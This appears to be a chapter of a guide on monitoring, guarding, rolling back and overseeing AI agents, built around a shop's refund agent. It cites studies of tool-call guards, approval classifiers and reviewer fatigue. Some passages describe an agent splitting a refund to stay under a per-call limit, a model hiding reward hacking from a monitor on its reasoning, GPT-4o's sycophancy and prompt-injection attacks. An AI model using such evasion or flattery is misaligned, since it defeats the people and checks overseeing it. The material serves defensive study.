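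Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described software that manages itself by repeating four steps. Engineers call the loop MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge. For the refund agent it might work like this:

1. Monitor: collect traces, error counts and the results of rechecked cases.
2. Analyse: decide whether something has gone wrong, and where.
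3. Plan: choose a response, such as returning to last week's version.
4. Execute: carry it out.

The knowledge is the information all four steps use, such as the agent's normal error rate and a list of earlier versions. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) distinguishes the managed system, which does the work, from the managing system, which runs the loop. The shop should keep the two separate because a faulty agent can't be relied on to assess its own faults.

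In an example from Kephart and Chess, an accounting system installs an upgrade with five new modules. Minutes later, three of them produce wrong output in tests, and the system immediately returns to the old version. It analyses the logs afterwards, works out which module caused the problem and sends a report to a developer. The system can revert first because going back to a version that worked doesn't require knowing what broke.

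Later designs add checks between the steps. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) puts a deterministic validation step between planning and execution, arguing that no rule can constrain a planner that can also execute its own plans. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) adds a gate that determines whether a person must approve the repair, and a check afterwards that the system has recovered. It uses fixed rules for familiar failures and language-model agents only when the diagnosis depends on context. If a model proposes a repair to the shop's systems, the gateway should check it like any other tool call.

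### Responses from easy to hard to undo

| Response | Example | How the shop undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny with a reason | Refuse a $140 refund and name the $100 limit | The agent sends a corrected call |
| Repair the call | Pay the original card instead of a gift card | Reverse the payment |
| Retry | Repeat a lookup that timed out | Nothing to undo, unless the call moved money |
| Slow down | Cut the agent from 60 calls a minute to 10 | Raise the limit |
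| Stop after repeated failures | Suspend the refund tool while the payment system is down | Resume, with some customers still waiting |
| Switch to a fallback model | Send model calls to another provider | Switch back and recheck the fallback's decisions |
| Roll back an update | Return to last week's agent | Release the update again |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel the agent's payment key | Issue a new key and finish the interrupted work |
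| Retrain | Train the model further on corrected cases | Restore the old weights, if someone kept them |

The order is rough, because a repaired payment can be harder to reverse than a rate limit. But it gives a sensible default, which is to require stronger evidence for automatic responses that are harder to undo. None of these responses recovers money the agent has already paid out.

### What agents do after a denial

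A denial costs little, but the customer still has a broken lamp. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured what agents do next. Their system, LeanGuard, checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs. It allows a call only if all of these hold:

- at least one rule permits the call
- every requirement that applies is met, such as the customer's confirmation of this exact change
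- no rule forbids the call
- every check runs without an error

The last condition blocks the payment Cedar would have made for the lamp delivered 45 days ago. Rules can also refer to earlier events. The researchers proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the policy. As with Cedar and Tether, this does not prove that the policy is the right one. A model drafted the rules, and people corrected them.

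Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted each task once without the guard, once with a denial stating only that the call had not run, and once with feedback that named the broken rule and gave a hint.

Without the guard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true count may be higher because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented. With the guard, the agents executed none, but the design guarantees this because the same policy blocks the calls and counts the violations. The researchers also had a language model judge the runs against the benchmark's original written policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without the guard, 5.6% when the guard only denied calls, and 6.5% when it also gave feedback, though the model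 made some clear mistakes.

The guard had a cost in completed tasks:

| Agent's model | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| **All** | **72.7%** | **68.9%** | **70.9%** |

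Bare denials lowered success by 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Denials with feedback lowered it by 1.8 points, which could be chance (p = 0.21), as could the difference between the two kinds of denial (p = 0.13). The largest model did worse with feedback. It solved 43 tasks only with bare denials, but in 35 of them the agent in the feedback condition never received a denial, so feedback can't have caused those failures.

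Nearly all of the loss came from retail tasks. Part of it may be due to a retail rule that lets an agent modify each order only once. This rule is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls.

The evidence that feedback changes behaviour is better. Agents repeated the call and got the same denial after 30% of denials without feedback, compared with 22% of denials with it. With feedback, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the number of cases in which agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action rose from 34 to 48 (p = 0.02). Those 48 cases were only 9.1% of the denied actions, though many of the others should never have gone through.

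In a separate test with prompt injection, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents in this test had no permission to change anything, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75%. The attacks that still succeeded caused harm through the agent's text, not its tool calls.

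### Repairing the call without the model

LeanGuard can also look for a permitted call close to the denied one. It tries up to 32 changes to the arguments, such as another payment method, and returns the first that it can prove the policy allows. The researchers ran this search afterwards on the recorded denials. Most of them had no fix of that kind:

| What the denied call needed | Denials |
|---|---|
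| Different argument values | 252 |
| A tool from the agent's own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |
| **Total** | **1,613** |

The search found a provable repair for 88 of the 252, or 5% of all denials, and took a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the repair was to send the refund to the order's original payment method. No agent received any of these repairs, so their effect on completed tasks is unknown. Agents that later made the repaired call on their own succeeded in 16 of 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but those agents may have been doing better anyway.

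A proof that the policy allows a call doesn't show that the customer wants it. The shop's policy would allow a $100 refund in place of a denied $140 one, but the customer would be $40 short and might never reach an employee who could approve the full amount. Someone therefore has to write a second rule for LeanGuard that defines which changes preserve the user's intent. That rule would let it send a refund back to the card that paid for the lamp, but not lower the amount.

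### A second chance that may be enough by itself

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a "decision gate" that sends a doubtful tool call back to the agent with feedback. Ordinary code checks the facts in tool results. A small model, Kev-27B, answers yes/no questions about the conversation, and the gate acts only if the model's confidence that there is a problem is at least 95%. The agent gets up to two chances to revise a call that would change something, and its next proposal then runs unchecked. JevAct can therefore help an agent correct mistakes, but it can't enforce a limit, such as a cap on refunds.

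A second check runs when the agent is about to give up or transfer the customer. If troubleshooting steps remain, the gate lists them and prompts the agent to try again.

On telecom tasks, where giving up early is a common failure, all eight agents improved. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. It rose from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 74.6% to 82.5% for Opus 5.5. On airline tasks, that share rose for four agents and fell for two. The telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may depend heavily on how cooperative the simulated customers are.

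The researchers also tested whether the gate's verdicts help or whether the agent only needs a chance to reconsider. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the gate raised success on airline tasks from 50% to 72% in a single trial, while a placebo that sent every such call back once left it at 50%. In a different test with gpt-oss-120b, sending back every call or random ones helped as much as the full gate. A company that tries such a gate should also test the placebo, since for some agents it would work as well and cost less to build.

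Feedback can also address only the errors the gate detects. JevAct's questions missed 42 of the 101 incorrect calls in a labelled set because the questions were based on the company's policy, not on the user's request.

### Retries and circuit breakers

Systems usually retry after a technical failure, which is harmless for a lookup but can pay a refund twice. If a refund call times out, the payment system may have paid the $48 and lost only the confirmation. LeanGuard records each call before it runs and, if the outcome is unknown, blocks a repeat of any action that is allowed only once. The shop can also attach a unique number to each refund, which prevents a second payment if the payment system rejects numbers it has already paid.

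Retries multiply when several programs make them. If the shop's website, agent program and gateway each try three times, one refund can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the payment system. If heavy traffic has already slowed that system, the extra calls slow it further and cause more timeouts and retries. Engineers call this a retry storm. To prevent it, the shop should allow retries in only one of the three programs and lengthen the wait before each retry, for example to 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. Adding a random amount to each wait keeps thousands of callers from retrying at the same moment.

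A circuit breaker stops the calls altogether for a while. It has three states:

1. Closed: calls pass normally, and the breaker counts failures.
2. Open: after, say, five technical failures in a row, the breaker rejects every call at once for a minute. The agent tells customers that their refunds will take longer.
3. Half-open: after the minute, the breaker lets one call through. If it succeeds, normal traffic resumes. Otherwise the breaker opens again, for longer.

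If 1% of calls normally fail and the failures are independent, the chance that five given calls all fail is one in 10 billion. Five failures in a row therefore almost certainly have a common cause. The test call should be a status request rather than a payment, since a payment with an unknown outcome would create a new problem.

The shop can also use a breaker for an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden call. With bare denials, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model made 271 blocked calls for only 141 different actions. The breaker could end the attempt after the second identical denial and pass the customer to an employee.

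### A rollback rule for the refund agent

Suppose the shop sends 5% of its customers to a new version of the agent, which comes to about 17 refund requests a day. An employee can recheck all of them, without knowing which version made the decision. The old version gets 10% of cases wrong. The shop wants to catch a new version that gets 20% wrong, and sets this rule:

- **Measure:** the number of wrong decisions by the new version.
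- **Waiting time:** 100 cases, or about six days.
- **Threshold:** return to the old version automatically if 17 or more are wrong.

If the new version is exactly as good as the old one, the chance of 17 or more errors in 100 cases is 2.1%. That is the chance of a false rollback. If it gets 20% wrong, the rule catches it 81% of the time. A shorter wait misses more bad versions, and a longer one exposes more customers to them:

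| Cases | Days | Roll back at | False rollback | Bad version caught | Extra wrong decisions from a bad version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 10 wrong | 2.5% | 56% | 5 |
| 100 | 6 | 17 wrong | 2.1% | 81% | 10 |
| 200 | 12 | 30 wrong | 1.6% | 97% | 20 |

If the shop had given the new version to everyone, six days would have produced about 200 extra wrong decisions instead of 10.

False rollbacks only delay good updates, so the shop could reasonably accept more of them. Lowering the threshold to 15 errors in 100 cases raises the chance of a false rollback to 7.3% and catches 92% of bad versions. But even if each harmless update has only a 2.1% chance of being rolled back, a shop that releases 20 of them a year has about a one-in-three chance of withdrawing at least one.

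These figures assume that the shop counts the errors once, at the end. To be able to roll back after any case, it can use the e-process described earlier, which would typically catch the bad version in about four days, with at most a 5% chance of a false rollback.

The rule also assumes that the old version would still get 10% wrong. In the week before Christmas both versions may do worse, and the shop would wrongly blame the update. The shop could instead recheck 100 cases from each version in the same week and roll back if the new one made at least nine more mistakes. The chance of a false rollback stays near 2%, but the rule now catches only about 62% of bad versions, because both counts vary by chance.

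Crashes need a faster rule. If 1% of conversations normally end in a technical failure, the chance of three or more failures among the first ten is about 1 in 9,000, so the shop could roll back if that happens, less than a day after release.

### April 2025: OpenAI withdraws an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a much larger rollback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions.

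OpenAI staff, rather than an automatic threshold, triggered the withdrawal of the ChatGPT model. They spent two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, a quick step that reduced the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

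An automatic rule might well have kept the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The other test results also looked good, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. The only warning before release came from some expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the company decided that the users' approval outweighed it. The shop would have the same weakness if it rolled back its agent only when customers complained, since customers would have little reason to complain about an agent that paid every claim.

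### When the correction does the damage

Automatic rerouting can cause traffic to oscillate between models. Suppose a rule gives all of tomorrow's traffic to whichever version made fewer mistakes in today's tests. If the two are equally good, chance decides the winner each day, so the system switches on about half of all days. Load can also cause oscillation. When the main model slows down and its traffic moves to a fallback, the main model recovers because it is idle, the traffic returns, and it slows down again.

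The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for switching back than for switching away. The shop might leave the main model when 20% of its calls fail, but return only after test calls have failed less than 2% of the time for half an hour. It would then move traffic back a tenth at a time. After a rollback, the software shouldn't release the same update again unless somebody has changed it. A fallback model also needs its own tests before it takes any traffic.

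**Wrongful shutdown.** An anomaly detector with a 3% false positive rate would flag about ten harmless conversations a day at the shop. If every flag revoked the agent's credentials, customers would lose the service each time. Even a justified revocation can leave work half done. If the agent loses access after paying a refund but before recording it in the order database, the next session may pay the refund again.

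Attackers can also deliberately cause a shutdown. If five denied refunds in a row suspended the refund tool for everyone, one person could shut it down by asking for $10,000 five times. The shop should count denials separately for each customer and suspend the whole tool only for failures that customers can't produce at will. Revoking the agent's key makes sense when the evidence is specific, such as when the key appears on a machine where the agent doesn't run.

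Retraining a system on its own results can reinforce its mistakes. If a shop's agent refuses every complaint about chipped table legs, the shop's records will contain no valid claim of that kind. A new model trained on those records will learn that such claims fail, and its refusals will strengthen the pattern in the next set of records. More data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, so the shop needs some cases that the agent didn't decide, such as a random sample of complaints sent straight to an employee.

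User feedback provides limited evidence of what a system needs to correct. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) applied the MAPE loop to an assistant that answers questions for NVIDIA's employees. It handled about 2,000 queries a week, and in three months users marked 495 answers as bad, roughly 2% of the total. The researchers found that few users gave feedback, that dissatisfied users were more likely to give it, and that comments sometimes blamed the wrong thing.

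The researchers then looked for the causes, partly by hand. In 26 of the 495 cases, the system had sent the question to the wrong specialist component, such as sending a question about vacation days to the component for public holidays. About another 3.2% came from badly rephrased questions. Retraining to fix the misrouting let an 8-billion-parameter model replace a 70-billion-parameter one, with 96% accuracy and 70% less delay. This is useful, but the two faults explained only about one in 12 complaints and people did much of the analysis, so the paper's description of the assistant as "self-improving" is generous.

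### Why a monitor's output is a risky training signal

Training a model directly on the alarms it causes can teach it to evade the monitor. A penalty for every alarm rewards any change that prevents alarms, whether the model stops the bad behaviour or continues it in a form that the monitor misses. If the shop penalized its agent for every refund above $100 that the gateway denied, the agent might learn to ask an employee, or it might learn to split a $140 refund into two of $70, each within the per-call limit. The number of alarms would fall to zero in both cases.

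Google observed something similar in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, meaning that it got a high score without doing the task properly, a problem that researchers call reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the safety report on the company's Gemini 4 Argon model:

| Measure | Change during training |
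|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the view that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention shortcuts less. The first run was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

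The GPT-4o update had a related fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also used such ratings to judge the update. A model trained to win approval will tend to get good approval ratings, whether or not its answers have improved.

A company can still use its alarms to find and fix the tool, instructions or training task that made a shortcut possible, and then see whether the alarms stop. If it does train the model on one monitor's output, it should keep a second monitor out of training and have people check a sample of the cases that neither monitor flagged. The second monitor also loses its independence if the company keeps retraining the model until that monitor stops raising alarms too.

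## When does a person need to decide?

The shop's agent can't issue refunds over $100, so an employee has to decide on those. With only a few such cases a day, the employee has time to read each one. A programmer who supervises a coding agent may get hundreds of approval prompts in one session, most of them for harmless commands.

### How carefully people approve

Claude Code normally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were safe.

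A better test is to insert a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on code in a test environment, and 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so people at work may do better.

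Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these excessive actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group received fewer prompts (an average of 10.9 instead of 18) but blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions. Some approvals may have been reasonable, because a person can want a lounge pass without having asked for one.

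### A classifier in place of the prompt

Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, hands most of these approvals to a model:

1. Fixed rules come first. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no further check.
2. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither the agent nor a hostile web page can argue for approval.
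3. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If it blocks, a second stage reasons about the same input and makes the final decision.
5. A denial goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks the user. If it is running without a user, it stops.

Anthropic published these error rates in March:

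| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% represents nine missed actions, so the actual false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

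In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out unflagged sessions and users chose their own mode.

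OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, in which a model reviews the agent's requests to act outside its isolated environment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 of which needed to leave that environment. Each of the 720 would previously have interrupted the user. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials, so only three cases reached the user. In artificial tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions that went too far.

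### Limits that nobody stated

Results from outside the two companies look much worse at first. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 deliberately vague tasks, such as deleting old files without saying whose. They then added a statement of the limits to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

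| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, vague request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, vague request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor the tools' output contained the rule the action broke. A better classifier therefore couldn't have applied the rule, but the user presumably could have stated it. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. A person's decision therefore seems to help more at the start of a task than at the fiftieth prompt. However, the stated limits came from the benchmark's own answers, and a real user would probably forget a few.

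### When a review is worth its cost

An action should run automatically if the loss that a review would prevent is smaller than the cost of the review:

*p* × *r* × *L* < *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *r* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a wrong action, and *C* the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. With invented figures and a reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes, the shop gets these answers:

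| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Loss a review prevents | Cost of review and delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 refund | 2% | $20 | $0.32 | $2.50 | Automatic |
| $5,000 refund | 2% | $5,000 | $80 | $20 | Person |
| Deleting the customer database for good | 0.1% | $2 million | $1,600 | $200 | Person |
| Deleting it with a tested way to undo | 0.1% | $20,000 | $16 | $200 | Automatic |

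Being able to undo a database deletion changes whether a person needs to decide, because a mistake would then lose the shop a few hours of sales instead of the whole business. But the refund agent never needs to delete the database, so the shop should forbid that call outright.

Uncertainty about *p* hardly matters for the small refund, because review is worthwhile only if more than 15% of such refunds are wrong. For the permanent deletion, review is worthwhile if more than one in 8,000 is wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the agent errs less often than that, the shop would need about 24,000 deletions without a mistake. Nobody has such a record, so a person should decide whether to delete.

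The rule also depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch. If the employee caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, reviewing the $5,000 refund would cost $20 and prevent an average loss of only $13.60. The shop should then improve the review rather than pay the refund automatically. It should also apply the rule to daily totals, because 250 wrong refunds of $20 cost as much as one of $5,000.

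Each review also leaves the reviewer with less attention for the next. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but whose catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumed decline, and no real people took part. In the same simulation, an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the system escalated most routine actions, the malicious action was approved 40% of the time.

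### What a reviewer needs to see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command that starts a script but not what the script would do to the user's files.

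People can also check the wrong thing. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some users said they approved actions and requested fixes while checking only whether the final result worked.

An employee reviewing a $5,000 refund should see the order, the delivery date and earlier refunds directly from the shop's records, along with the customer's own words and photos. The screen should also show which rule stopped the payment and whether the shop could get the money back. The agent's recommendation should come last. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own.

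A model that reviews actions also needs facts that the action itself may not include. A command to cancel a computing job, for example, may contain only the job's number. Even when told the limits, models in Yang and colleagues' common test approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations without the earlier tool results and 4% with them. But those results can also contain an attacker's instructions, so Anthropic withholds them from its classifier.

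A reviewer may need more choices than yes and no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AWS service that lets a person change the details of an action before it runs. It also lists reviewing whole plans, which may hold people's attention better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they receive, compared with 3% of individual prompts.

### Alerts, and errors that raise none

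The shop's anomaly detector raises about ten false alarms a day, which would take an employee about 100 minutes to review at ten minutes each. The employee should start with cases where a lot of money is at stake and the shop can still stop the payment. The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. A held refund should stay unpaid until someone is available, while a flag on a harmless lookup can wait until morning.

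Auditing a random sample of unflagged decisions can show roughly how many mistakes the monitors miss, which reviewing alerts alone can't. Suppose the shop's monitors flag 300 of a month's 10,000 decisions, and 90 of those turn out to be wrong. An employee then rechecks 300 random decisions from the other 9,700 and finds six mistakes, or 2%. That suggests about 194 unflagged mistakes, though the true number could be from about 70 to 420. By that estimate, the monitors found about a third of all mistakes (90 of 284).

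Each decision has only a 3% chance of being in that sample, so the audit would probably miss a single disastrous one. The shop should therefore also recheck every large payment. To test the reviewers, it can add a few fake payment requests to their queue that they should refuse. The share they refuse is the *r* in the cost rule.

### Who may change a rule or switch off a monitor

A careful review achieves little if the agent, or anyone in a hurry, can turn it off. Claude Code has several protections against this. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a settings file inside a project can't switch a session into auto mode or the mode that bypasses most checks, so a stranger's code can't loosen the controls when someone opens it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that rules denying a tool apply in every mode. The classifier also has instructions to block an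 agent that tries to disable logging or edit its own permissions.

Users still loosen the rules themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, often one broad enough to allow almost any program to run. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these permissions.

At the shop, the customer-service manager might propose raising the $100 limit, but someone in finance should approve the change. The agent's credentials should not allow it to edit any rule. Switching off a monitor or putting the gateway into log-only mode should require two people, an end date, and a record that neither of them can delete. Any employee on duty should be able to stop the agent, with the manager's approval needed only to restart it.

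### Wrongful bans and appeals

Model providers face the same choice when they suspend accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives these figures for January to June 2026:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 42,000 |

Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. The new total averages about 63,000 bans a day. Having a person review each ban for five minutes before it took effect would require more than 650 people working eight-hour days, so automatic bans followed by appeals are probably the only practical system for most accounts.

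Anthropic overturned about 11% of the appealed bans, or 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure is the error rate, because people who run thousands of fraudulent accounts may rarely appeal and some honest users don't try to.

Reversing a wrongful ban doesn't give a business back the days its agents were offline. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in and fill out a form, and says replies are taking longer than normal. Members of a suspended organization can request a review. Warnings to API customers depend on violations across the whole account, so a few abusive shoppers could put a shop's access at risk. A provider should therefore have a person review an established business account before suspending it, unless serious harm is under way.

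In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge online platforms' decisions about their content and accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. These figures are weak evidence about AI providers. Anthropic reports under the Act only for certain features of Claude.ai, so an API customer may not have the same right.

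An appeal also needs evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of account suspensions, the platforms didn't give the Centre the content it needed to review their decisions. A provider should therefore keep the material behind a ban until the appeal deadline has passed.

### Is human approval a real safeguard?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except under a special rule for remote biometric identification. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus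 on AI has been published* confirms that the article, like the logging duties, will apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027.

A recruiter could have all these powers and still confirm every rejection in four seconds. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks list what overseers must do but barely address whether people can realistically do it. They still consider human oversight essential, because nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognize fatigue. Their position paper doesn't test whether these measures work for agents.

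Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval prompts make systems less safe, because frustrated users switch to full access or write rules that permit almost everything. Anthropic makes a similar case. Both companies gain commercially from agents that work without interruption, but the test with 1,053 people supports their argument about routine prompts.

The two sides disagree less about rare, serious decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and OpenAI warns that its reviewer could approve a harmless-looking request from a model that is hiding its intentions. The harder problem is that people may get worse at rare decisions once software makes all the ordinary ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that operators lose the skills they need to step in as automation takes over more of their work. An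 employee who handles only disputed $5,000 refunds may forget what a normal claim looks like. The monthly audit of 300 random cases would help with that too.
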